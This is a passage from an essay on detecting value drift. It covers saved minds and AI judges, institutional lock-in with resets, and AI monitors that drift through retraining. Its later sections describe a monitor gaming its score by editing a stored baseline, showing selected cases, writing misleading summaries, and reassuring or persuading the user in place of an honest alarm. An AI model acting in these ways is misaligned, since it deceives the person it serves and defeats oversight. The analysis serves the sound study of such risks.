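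Each extra auditor adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who dissents may also be the one who has drifted, so disagreement is a good reason to check the old records but not to adopt the dissenter's view.

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how people escaped a similar circle with temperature. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, an experimenter needs a thermometer he can trust, but his thermometer contains mercury. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other, instead of asking which substance was correct. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave readings several degrees apart at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he filled them with air of different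 densities.

Regnault had deliberately made his thermometers different from each other, so their agreement was informative. Their agreement didn't prove them accurate, because they could all have been wrong in the same way.

Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old one. They trusted their sense of hot and cold enough to accept the first thermometers. Later they trusted thermometers enough to overrule their senses, for example when lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water.

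Moral thinking often works like this. People adjust their principles to fit their verdicts on cases, and their verdicts to fit their principles, until they reach what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A woman who believes that charity begins at home may read about a child she could have saved for the price of a dinner, find that she can't accept what her principle implies, and revise it. Her principles and reactions can correct each other only if some of them haven't drifted. If her reactions have faded along with her principles, she will be comfortable with both, and they will fit together perfectly at 3%.

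It can also turn into gradual drift, and BIPM's way of recording changes is worth copying. Every few years, BIPM compares the laboratories' kilograms and adjusts the world's average. The adjustments have been 2, 5 and 5 µg, all well within the uncertainty of 20 µg. BIPM states each new figure as the total change since 2019, so readers can see the 12 µg total, and a laboratory can remove the adjustments to find out how much its own kilogram has changed. Suppose a charity's trustees lower the share of income they ask members to give from 10% to 3%, one point at a time over seven reviews, with a sensible explanation at each. No single review would look like drift. If the minutes always gave the total change since the founding, the seventh set would show a drop of seven points, and an outsider could go through the seven explanations in order.

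## Earlier versions of a mind as judges

If one of the founders still existed exactly as she was on the founding day, she would be an ideal outside judge for the trustees who lowered their 10% in seven steps. She wouldn't have sat through the seven reviews, and she could answer questions she never wrote about. A preference model only approximates such a person, while a saved mind that someone could restart would be the earlier judge herself.

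Engineers can save an AI model exactly, because it is a file of numbers, but nobody can save a human mind today. Storage would be easy, and the difficulties would begin when somebody restarted the mind and told it things. Suppose three cities each keep a copy of the file, each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed on any given day, and the other cities replace a lost copy within a day. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three copies on the same day at some point in fifty years is about 1 in 55,000.

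### Fresh copies of one saved state

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers whole brain emulations, software models that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. To keep copies from getting tired or bored, an employer could save an emulation when it was most alert, run a copy for one short task, delete it, and start the next task with a new copy of the saved state.

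The same routine would keep the workers' values fixed. The employer could put copies through staged situations and inspect their software until it knew whom they were loyal to. A copy that kept working might change its values as it had new experiences, so it would agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time. Shulman points out that a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of such copies, which could uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

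Some jobs need more knowledge than the saved state has. Shulman proposes letting a copy learn what it needs, saving it again, and making further copies from the new file. But if the learning has changed the copy's values, every copy made from the new file starts with the changed values.

The file also preserves the person's mood. If a woman saves her mind on an irritable morning, a thousand copies will all start out irritable, and their agreement will be weak evidence of her settled views. She should save her mind on several days, just as she should spread a written snapshot over several evenings.

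In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) replied that Shulman seemed to picture a mind's values as a small file, separate from the rest of the mind. Hanson doubted that values separate so easily. When parts of a large system adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He also expected less innovation, because copies that work as lawyers and copies that work as plumbers learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that is good at both. He thought property rights and contracts could achieve most of the cooperation Shulman hoped for with fewer resources.

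The objection about innovation matters less for a judge, who only has to give a verdict and needn't master every trade. Hanson's doubt about separating values from the rest of a mind is more serious, because a judge has to learn about a new case before deciding it, and learning about it may change her values.

### Three signs of drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years once artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They don't claim that anyone will or should do this. The institution would store its goals as one or more minds and restart them whenever a case is unclear. The minds could be emulated people, but they expect newly designed AI systems to be more stable, because human values change with hunger, age and social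 pressure, and copies of one person might fight over whose happiness comes first.

A freshly started judge has had no time to drift, but she still has to learn about the case. The paper therefore describes three signs that distinguish drift from a sensible response to new information.

An invented case shows how the signs would work. In 2026 a charity for bereaved families saves a copy of its founder's mind. By 2076 doctors can end a person's grief with a single treatment, and most families have their children treated within a week of a parent's death. The trustees want to know whether the founder would have paid for the treatment. They restart her, and one copy spends a year studying the treatment and comes to favour it.

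**She contradicts a value she once stated clearly.** Suppose the founder wrote in 2026 that nobody should ever hide a death from a child. If the copy now favours a version of the treatment that makes children forget their parent has died, any sensible reader of the note would see the conflict.

The trustees start another copy, tell her just enough to follow the discussion, and give her a short, faithful summary of the new view, such as "After a year's study, you think we should treat four-year-olds without asking them." If she is confident that this breaks a rule she never wanted broken, the copy who studied the treatment may have drifted. The paper therefore suggests that less-informed versions of a mind supervise and test the better-informed ones. They could question the better-informed versions about their reasoning, and simple AI systems could search for accurate summaries that would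 make the less-informed versions object.

This needs care because a summary can make almost any good decision sound terrible. For example, "Strangers cut open an unconscious child's chest" describes heart surgery. According to the paper, the institution would need either a strict definition of "faithful" or a very high bar before the less-informed version could overrule the better-informed one.

**Her verdict depends on something she thinks should be irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.** To test this, the trustees start 40 fresh copies. Twenty hear from grateful families first and then from critics, and the other twenty hear the critics first. The wording varies a little within each group, because identical copies with identical briefings might all give the same answer. Suppose 15 copies in the first group approve of the treatment and only 6 in the second. Chance would rarely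 produce so large a difference, so the order of the briefing affected at least some of the verdicts. The paper proposes letting copies compare their conclusions and advise on how to brief the next ones, which should remove much of the arbitrariness but not all of it.

Some drift shows none of these signs. A year of skilful propaganda might lead all 40 copies to love the same dictator, whichever speech they heard first. A less-informed copy would object only if loving a dictator broke one of her firmest rules, and she may never have had a rule about it.

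### Briefing the founder in 2076

If the trustees ask the founder whether to pay for the treatment, she will ask what treatment they mean. Somebody has to explain how it works and what happens to the children who have it and those who don't. Some words will need explaining too. By 2076, people may say a child has "recovered" when she no longer feels the loss, while the founder would take the word to mean that the child has learned to live with the loss.

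The person who explains all this lives in 2076. A reader of *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013), a forum post about what happens when someone keeps improving their own values, pointed out that nobody can take in all the facts. So someone has to choose what to tell a person and in what order, and that choice will affect her conclusions. For example, a hundred heart-warming stories might make her care more about others, and a hundred stories of cruelty might make her care less.

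Suppose the trustees choose nine briefers, including doctors, parents and opponents of the treatment. Each briefs a fresh copy of the founder, and that copy rates from 0 to 10 how well the treatment fits the charity's purpose.

rating = rating after a fair briefing + bias common to all briefers + bias of this briefer

Biases that differ between copies show up as disagreement. The copy briefed by an enthusiastic doctor gives an 8 and the one briefed by an opponent gives a 4, so the trustees can see that the briefing affects the score. Averaging also reduces these biases, provided they are independent and lean in both directions.

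Suppose that treated children hardly ever mention the dead parent again. This would have disturbed the founder in 2026, and knowing it would lower her rating by 3 points. But most of the briefers grew up with treated classmates, so the silence seems normal to them. Even the opponents don't mention it, because they object to the price. The table assumes that a single briefer's own bias is typically 1.5 points.

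| Copies briefed | Typical error from individual biases | Error from the common omission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 3 |

If a fair briefing would have led the founder to a rating of 3, the copies will average about 6. Briefing more copies only makes the trustees more confident in the wrong rating. The founder's values haven't changed in fifty years, but everything she knows about the treatment comes from people whose values may have drifted.

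The omission also makes the trustees' own drift look smaller. A saved mind should make it easy to separate drift from learning, because the trustees can give the founder the new facts and see what she concludes. If they rate the treatment 9 and her copies average 6, they will calculate an unexplained gap of 3 points when the real gap is 6.

To reduce the common bias, the trustees can let the founder ask questions. She may well ask what the children say about their mothers, but she can't ask about things she would never imagine. They can also show her long, unedited recordings of families, though somebody still has to pick the families. Or they could keep copies of her mind from several dates. A copy saved in 2046, when the treatment was new, would remember both treated and untreated children and might think the silence worth mentioning. Her values may have drifted for twenty years by then,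 but she probably overlooks different things from the people of 2076.

There may also be no fair way to brief the founder. If she approves of the treatment after one briefing and rejects it after another that is equally accurate and complete, her values in 2026 may not have settled the question. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution in this position could choose an option that is imperfect but clearly not catastrophic. For example, the charity might pay for the treatment only when an older child asks for it.

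### Testers who hear the same argument

Testing whether the copy who spent a year studying the treatment has drifted may require other copies to follow her reasoning, and an argument that changed her values could then change theirs. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They propose that a few testers who remain unaffected and suspect what has happened can raise the alarm. The institution then resets both the copy under test and the testers to an earlier state.

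A majority vote would not work here. Suppose a misleading argument has an 80% chance of persuading each of ten testers, independently. It will persuade at least six of them, and so win the vote, about 97% of the time. But at least one tester will remain unpersuaded about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), which is enough if one tester can raise the alarm. Letting one tester raise the alarm also produces more false alarms. If each tester wrongly suspects drift 2% of the time, at least one of the ten will do so about 18% of the time.

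The 89% is too optimistic if the testers are copies of one mind, because an argument that exploits a weakness in one copy will probably work on the others. One critic of the scheme imagined a civilisation committed to producing happiness, in which an AI finds a convincing but mistaken argument for a more efficient method. If every AI shares the flaw that makes the argument convincing, none of them will object. Someone replied that the civilisation could repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems review it. The testers also don't all need to see the same material. A tester who sees only the conclusion can't be misled by the argument, but she also can't recognise a good one.

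Resetting the testers may also erase their memory of what alarmed them, so they could meet the same argument again a week later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could build simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep other systems away from them. Such filtering would prevent drift, but it would also be censorship.

### Changes that a reset would block

The paper acknowledges this drawback. Its methods work against every kind of change, including the changes from reflection and learning that its authors hope many institutions would want. An institution frightened enough of drift could stop all philosophy, and then even an incoherent set of values might last, because nobody would examine it. It could also halt technological progress to avoid new dilemmas.

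Suppose the former racist from earlier had saved his mind at twenty and given it a veto over later changes. The saved copy would hear an accurate summary, "You will come to think that people of all races are equals," and take it as proof that something had gone badly wrong.

Readers of *Mahatma Armstrong* disagreed about how much say the first version of a mind should have. One thought that each new version should plead its case to the first, which should always remain the reference point. Another imagined an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next, and concluded that the first version should have no vote until it has heard all the arguments.

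But hearing all the arguments may change the first version, just as the evidence might change the young racist, and the first version was useful as a judge because it hadn't changed. One reader suggested simulating a debate between the first and last versions and accepting the change if the first was convinced. Another asked whether being convinced by hypnosis would count.

The trustees can at least use the founder's saved mind to find out what changed her verdict, by restarting her many times and leaving out a different fact or argument each time. If she approves of the treatment only when she hears that untreated children often become ill, her approval depends on a factual claim that the trustees can check. But if she approves only after three weeks with a charming advocate, they have reason to be suspicious.

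Formation Research, a group that studies how values or power might become permanently entrenched, proposes restarts for the opposite purpose, to prevent an AI system or an emulated dictator from holding power forever. Each restart would return the ruler's goals to an earlier state that no longer fitted the world, giving others an opportunity to end its control. The same mismatch is a reason not to let the founder run the charity in 2076, though the trustees can ask for her opinion without having to follow it.

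### The minds that are reset

Each of the 40 copies in the briefing test wakes up in 2076 and learns that nearly everyone she loved has died. She spends an afternoon discussing children's grief, and then the trustees delete her. If she is conscious, the test may wrong her, and a thorough investigation would need far more than 40 copies.

Shulman thought that some people would agree to be deleted and replaced by an earlier copy of themselves. On Parfit's view, psychological connection is what matters in survival, so being replaced by a copy from the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a drunken evening. In a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But Shulman noted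 that the survey was about a person's successor, not a copy made earlier. He also suggested that people who don't share Parfit's view might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

The founder's consent in 2026 may not be enough, because each copy remembers consenting but could change her mind during the afternoon. The middle-aged Russian also wanted to revoke his document, but he stayed alive while his wife decided. The trustees also have to record such objections before they delete a copy, or they will lose evidence about the founder's values.

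Finnveden and colleagues say that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, they say, an institution that relied on resets might be a moral catastrophe. They think it may be possible to build AI minds that resets don't harm. They examine the methods anyway, partly because unscrupulous people might use them.

### Thinking for ten thousand years

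Some proposals for safe AI would give the saved mind as much time as possible, leaving important decisions to whatever a person would conclude after thinking for, say, ten thousand years. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, asks whether the conclusions would still be his own if he were that person. He distinguishes thinking that solves a set problem from thinking that changes the thinker's values. He would expect little drift if ten copies of him each spent a week on ten theorems, but thinks a copy that spent ten thousand years on morality would very likely drift.

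In *Mahatma Armstrong*, a man decides to become more altruistic. His successors extend their concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things, and the last minds even the destruction of objects. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* described two ways such a process can fail. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be.) Some failures become obvious after one or two steps, so short trials would catch them. In others, which only a long trial would reveal, a person makes thousands of small, reasonable adjustments and ends up a psychopath who approves of the result.

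Suppose each year of reflection permanently changes one in a thousand of the founder's remaining original convictions. A yearly comparison would show almost no change, since 99.9% would survive from one year to the next. But only 37% would be left after a thousand years, and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. Some of the changes might be improvements, but hardly any of her original convictions would remain to judge them by.

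Armstrong proposed checking how many different conclusions people reach from different starting values. If ten trillion sets of starting values led to only a thousand conclusions, he would consider the process flawed, because it would determine the result more than the people's own values did. A reader objected that any search for good answers can have far fewer endpoints than starting points. The objection is fair, since people who begin with different beliefs about a sum should all reach the same answer. We therefore can't tell from convergence whether a process finds moral truth or just pushes everybody in the same direction.

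Others asked Armstrong why the copy couldn't spend its first few years working out how to guard against drift. He expected to fail at this with only the resources inside the simulation. One of the people who asked also thought that a person alone with his thoughts for even a few years would probably go mad. Armstrong compared the plan to locking researchers in a house without internet for ten years, which nobody would consider a sensible way to do research.

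Acting after too little thought is also risky. One reader suggests starting many copies with slight differences, letting them think for periods from a week to ten thousand years, and checking how closely they agree before looking at any of their conclusions. If the founder's copies agreed after ten years but disagreed widely after a hundred, she would have a reason to stop at ten. A fresh copy could then hear the ten-year answer and decide whether she recognised it as her own. A ten-thousand-year answer would be much harder to present to her, because whoever summarised it would have to explain ten thousand years of unfamiliar ideas.

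## When the AI monitor changes or manipulates

Nobody can save a copy of a human mind yet, so a person who wants a judge that lasts for decades is more likely to use an AI monitor. But the monitor may change over those decades, so that its reports no longer mean what they meant at the start. It may also change the person it is watching.

### A monitor that follows the person

Suppose a company sells a woman a monitor that reports once a year how far her values are from her baseline. She marks each report as fair or unfair, and the company retrains the monitor on her marks. She tends to mark a report as unfair when it measures her against a standard she has given up, so each retraining moves the monitor's baseline towards her current values.

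Say her values move 1 unit a year in the same direction, and each retraining closes half of the gap that the monitor has just reported. Then

next gap = half of the last gap + 1

The monitor reports a gap of 1 in the first year, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 in the next three. The gap levels off at 2, because each year the baseline closes half of it and she moves 1 more unit away. An alarm set at 3 will never sound. After 20 years she has moved 20 units, but the monitor reports a gap of only about 2 because the baseline has followed her for about 18.

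In general, the gap settles at her speed divided by the share of the gap that each retraining closes. The table assumes she moves 1 unit a year.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Gap reported after 20 years | When an alarm set at 3 sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen monitor) | 20 | Year 3 |
| 10% | 8.8 | Year 4 |
| 25% | 4.0 | Year 5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | Never |

Slower retraining helps only if she moves fast enough. If she moves half a unit a year, the monitor that closes 25% of the gap lets it settle at 2 units and also raises no alarm.

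The retrained monitor can still catch a sudden change. If the gap has settled at 2 and she then moves 5 units in one year, the monitor that closes half the gap reports 6, 4 and 3 over three years, and the alarm sounds each time. In the fourth year it reports 2.5 and the alarm stops. Anyone who read only that report would think she had recovered, although she has kept moving away from where she began. Such a monitor misses slow change, which people are also bad at noticing for themselves.

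The company could avoid this by logging how far each retraining moved the baseline. Adding up the log would recover the missing 18 units.

### What moves an AI model's values

The halving in this example is invented, but researchers have measured how training changes the positions AI models take. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked small open-weight models the same 550 questions on 11 contested topics at intervals during training. Another AI model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. This measures the positions a model expresses, which may differ from how it would act.

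Developers usually train a model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference optimisation). In one team's experiments, the example answers had the most influence on the models' positions, and they took effect quickly. One model trained on real conversations with an older chatbot became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and most of the change came within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on machine-written instructions instead made it 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration. A company that changes its training examples between versions could therefore change how its monitor judges people without meaning to.

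In the public datasets that developers commonly use for the second stage, the better and worse answers differ mostly in style. The team also built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the models became to support immigration under three training algorithms.

| Algorithm | Common public dataset | Built pairs, supportive answer marked as better |
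|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SimPO | +18 | +15 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from public datasets as minimal, but that description fits DPO better than SimPO. The clearest result is that DPO can move a model a long way when the paired answers disagree about values. It mostly amplified positions the model already leaned towards, and when the pairs favoured opposition, it moved the model only part of the way there. The constructed pairs barely moved the model under PPO, probably because PPO penalises a model for departing from its starting point.

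The woman's corrections to her monitor would resemble the built pairs, because the report she rejects ("your standard has fallen") and the one she accepts ("your standard is unchanged") differ in substance and not just in style. Her corrections might not move the monitor as far as the halving example assumes, depending on the algorithm and how much weight the company gives them.

A monitor can also change without retraining if it remembers earlier conversations. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked the positions that AI models took over five turns in 300 conversations. The model held the same position throughout in only 31.5% of them. In 26.6%, it was neutral or declined to answer at first, then agreed with the claim under discussion by the end. Models typically moved towards the user's side. Some may only have revealed a leaning they had from the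 start, and five turns are very different from twenty years of monitoring. A company can easily reduce the risk by starting each yearly assessment without any memory of previous conversations.

### What a frozen monitor cannot read

Freezing the monitor prevents all of these changes. A frozen monitor compares the woman with the same baseline in the same way every year, so in the example it would raise an alarm in year three. But like a frozen preference model, it goes out of date.

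Suppose in year fifteen a new law sends 7% of everyone's income to the charities the woman supports, and she cuts her own gifts from 10% to 3%, so the charities still receive 10% of her income. The monitor has no data on the law. Its only evidence is the 3% on her bank statement, so it falsely reports a drift of seven points.

One compromise is to split the monitor in two. The baseline and comparison method stay frozen, while a newer model reads her current records and describes them in terms the frozen part can use, such as "3% in gifts and 7% through a compulsory levy". But whether a compulsory levy counts as giving is partly a question of values, so drift can enter through the newer model's descriptions. Each time the company replaces the model that reads the records, it should first run the old and new models on the same year's records and have someone examine every disagreement. It can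 also test the new model on cases people have already scored.

### Which self scores the monitor

An AI system can influence people as well as misjudge them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing people's health worries satisfies them more than urging them to eat well. It would then ignore her original request and help her feel comfortable about fast food, and she really would end up satisfied.

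A reward function gives each outcome a score, and developers usually train an AI system to earn the highest total. They normally assume that the person's reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues instead let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's actions can change both the world and that state of mind, so the same action can earn different scores at different times.

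In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such material and scores it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the system shows him this material n times, his scores at each moment add up to

total = −100 + 100 × (n − 1)

The total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that looks at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time work roughly like this, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

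If only Bob's final state of mind counts, the system should convert him even if it can act only once. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial state of mind protects him if he starts out disliking the material. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will pull him back whenever he begins to have doubts. The paper calls this lock-in. This kind of scoring can also leave a person worse off by his later standards. In another example, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will keep encouraging him to write poetry even after he has come to hate it.

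Making the system short-sighted removes some bad incentives but creates others. A system that considers only the next click will show clickbait, even though clickbait makes users trust it less later. The paper compares eight objectives and finds a flaw in each. One of the most cautious allows the system to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, no action meets that condition.

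These are simple invented cases, and the comparisons with real training methods depend on simplifications. The cases show what a system would do if it maximised a score perfectly, so they are weaker evidence about the imperfect systems that companies sell.

### An honest alarm or a reassurance

Suppose the woman's standard for giving has begun to slip. Her monitor can warn her about this, or it can tell her that everybody's priorities change and that she is as generous as ever. If it reassures her, she gradually comes to believe it. The table gives invented scores for both actions, judged by her original values and by the values she holds afterwards.

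| Monitor's action | Score by her earlier values | Score by her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Honest alarm | +5 | +3 |
| Reassurance that shifts her | −5 | +9 |

The alarm is ten points better by her earlier values. By her later values, it is useful, but the reassurance is much more welcome. If the developers train the monitor on her later scores, it will learn to reassure her, even if it has no intention to deceive her, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns the higher score.

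The developers could give some weight to each set of values. With equal weights, the alarm scores 4 and the reassurance 2, so the monitor raises the alarm. If w is the weight on her later values,

alarm = 5 − 2w

reassurance = −5 + 14w

The two are equal when w is 0.625, so the monitor reassures her if her later values get more than 62.5% of the weight. A company that depends on her renewing her subscription has a reason to give those values more weight, because her later self decides whether to renew.

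If silence scores 0, the cautious rule that blocked everything in Bob's case works well here. The alarm scores higher than silence under both her earlier and later values, while the reassurance scores lower than silence under her earlier ones. But if she would later score the alarm −1 instead of +3, the rule would forbid the alarm too, and monitors couldn't warn the people who would most resent a warning.

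Scores like these also can't distinguish manipulation from teaching, since the former racist might have scored the evidence that changed his mind −5 beforehand and +9 afterwards. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable.

Some evidence suggests that people reward AI systems for influence they might have reason to worry about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which the AI model Claude could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The data don't show whether those users would still have approved a year later.

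### How a monitor can hide or create change

A monitor scored on keeping the woman content, or on keeping the reported gap small, can raise its score most directly by editing the baseline. If it changes "10%" in her old note to "5%", the gap falls from seven points to two.

The monitor can also choose which cases to show her. Suppose she has changed her verdict on 30 of her 100 anchor cases, and the monitor shows her 20 of the 100, including only two of the changed ones. Everything it shows her is genuine, but a random selection of 20 would include two or fewer changed cases only about 2% of the time.

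A summary can mislead without containing any false statements. "You have given to charity every month since you were twenty-five" and "you give less than a third of what you once considered the minimum" may both be true, and which one she reads will probably affect whether she looks any further.

Finally, the monitor can change the woman herself. If it persuades her that she was naive at twenty-five, the record will still show a gap of seven points, but she will no longer mind. A monitor scored on keeping the gap small could instead shame her every week until she went back to giving 10%. Her younger self might be pleased, but the woman would be giving that much because the monitor had worn her down.

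### How much AI conversations change people

The danger that a monitor will change the person depends on how far AI systems can move people's views, and for how long. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the question of values. In it, 53 people with an average age of about 23 rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral one.

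| Direction the chatbot argued for | People with complete data | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neither | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

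The study's design could exaggerate the chatbot's effect. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Some of these ratings would have moved back towards the middle without any persuasion, as the erratic examiners' marks did. The neutral conversations began with ratings near the middle of the scale on average, so they are a poor guide to the size of this shift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even so, the study is weak evidence that people's values changed lastingly, because it followed a small group for only two weeks and views about how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

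*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four much larger experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, an AI or a person tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, elite debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI models moved it by about 14. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

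Most of this influence faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned the participants again. For most of the opinion experiments, this was a median of ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. When people received a new bonus about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but it is the longest test of AI persuasion they know of.

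These results are fairly reassuring about a single conversation, even with an AI that is trying to persuade. But a monitor might talk to someone for twenty years, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each conversation with the monitor moves the woman only a tenth as far as the AI persuaders moved people, or 1.29 points. Suppose also that the shifts add up, and that each fades at the steady rate that would take 12.9 points down to 1.9 in ten months. Her total shift just after a conversation will then settle at

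1.29 ÷ (1 − share of a shift that remains at the next conversation)

| How often they talk | Share remaining at the next conversation | Total shift settles at about |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 10.0% | 1.4 points |
| Once a month | 82.6% | 7 points |
| Once a week | 95.7% | 30 points |

The weekly figure is probably too high, because arguments become less persuasive when someone hears them repeatedly. Real effects may also fade quickly at first and slowly later. But even a weak influence could matter if it is frequent enough, and in this model it would last as long as she kept using the monitor.

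AI can influence people without manipulating them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how 4,088 conversations with AI models changed people's views on 65 policy questions, and compared the changes with those in deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue with one another after receiving balanced information. The conversations shifted beliefs in a similar way, with no significant overall differences between the models. This suggests that ordinary conversations with AI can have an effect many people would welcome. But similar average changes don't show that each person had good reasons for changing their mind, and a monitor with a reason to reassure its customers might behave differently.

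A monitor would also know far more about a person than the AI models in most experiments did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether personal information makes AI more persuasive. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, but a 2025 study led by Hackenburg found only small benefits from personalisation. A psychological profile also contains much less information than twenty years of someone's notes, reasons and regrets.

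Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, the most common of the three severe types, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers also found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations and actions in 0.018%, but found no cases of distorted value judgements.

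The last result is weak evidence about value drift. The signs of a distorted value judgement included regret and resentment, as when a user wishes they had trusted their own instincts. A user whose values had shifted completely would approve of the outcome and express neither. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they also couldn't compare anyone's values before and after months of use. They acknowledge that distortion can leave no sign in a conversation and that their figures are probably too low.

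### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit on how far an AI system may change a person's preferences. They would measure this change at each point in time by comparing the person's expected preferences with the system to those expected under an alternative, such as having no system.

influence at one time = distance between expected preferences with the system and under the alternative

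total influence = sum of these distances over the whole period

The total must stay within a budget, and the distance at any one time must stay below a cap. Because the total adds up distances over time, a small lasting shift can count for more than a large brief one. A monitor that moves the woman 1 point and leaves her there for 20 years uses up 20 units, while one that moves her 5 points for a single year uses up 5. This weighting seems sensible for someone worried about value drift.

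Kanwal and Tran want the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits how far the person's preferences are from the alternative at any moment. It would allow a sudden jump to just below the cap but not a slow shift that eventually passed it. Comparing expected preferences can also miss influence in opposite directions. If a monitor is equally likely to make the woman give 3 points more or 3 points less, her expected giving stays the same and the formula gives an influence of zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this, because it compares the probability of each possible path of change with and without the system.

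The choice of alternative causes a deeper problem for a monitor. Suppose the woman would slip from 10% to 3% without the monitor, but an honest alarm keeps her at 10%. By this measure, the monitor has influenced her by seven points. If its influence were capped at three points, it would have to let her slip to 6%, even though she installed it to prevent such slips.

The alternative used for comparison can be a person rather than the absence of AI. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and a monitor could similarly be compared with an honest friend who has the same records. An alarm that the friend would also have raised would then not count against the budget, but any pressure beyond what the friend would apply would count. However, somebody whose own values may have drifted has to decide what an honest friend would say.

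Nobody can observe how the same woman would have turned out under the alternative. A company could estimate the average influence by keeping records for all new customers and randomly withholding reports from half of them for five years, but this would not reveal the monitor's effect on any particular customer. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) also points out that conversations with identical openings soon diverge because people respond differently. One customer might argue with her monitor every week while another accepts everything it says. The average would then combine the effects of very different conversations.

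Kanwal and Tran don't specify which alternative to use, how to measure distance or how large the budget should be, and they haven't tested the proposal in an experiment. For now, their proposal is more useful as a description of what a monitor's makers should try to measure than as a working safeguard.

### Taking power away from the monitor

Simpler measures can block some of the ways a monitor could hide drift. The woman can keep the original baseline where the monitor can read it but not edit it, and leave copies with two friends. She can also print out a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one character. If the file still produces the same code twenty years later, she can be confident that nobody has edited it.

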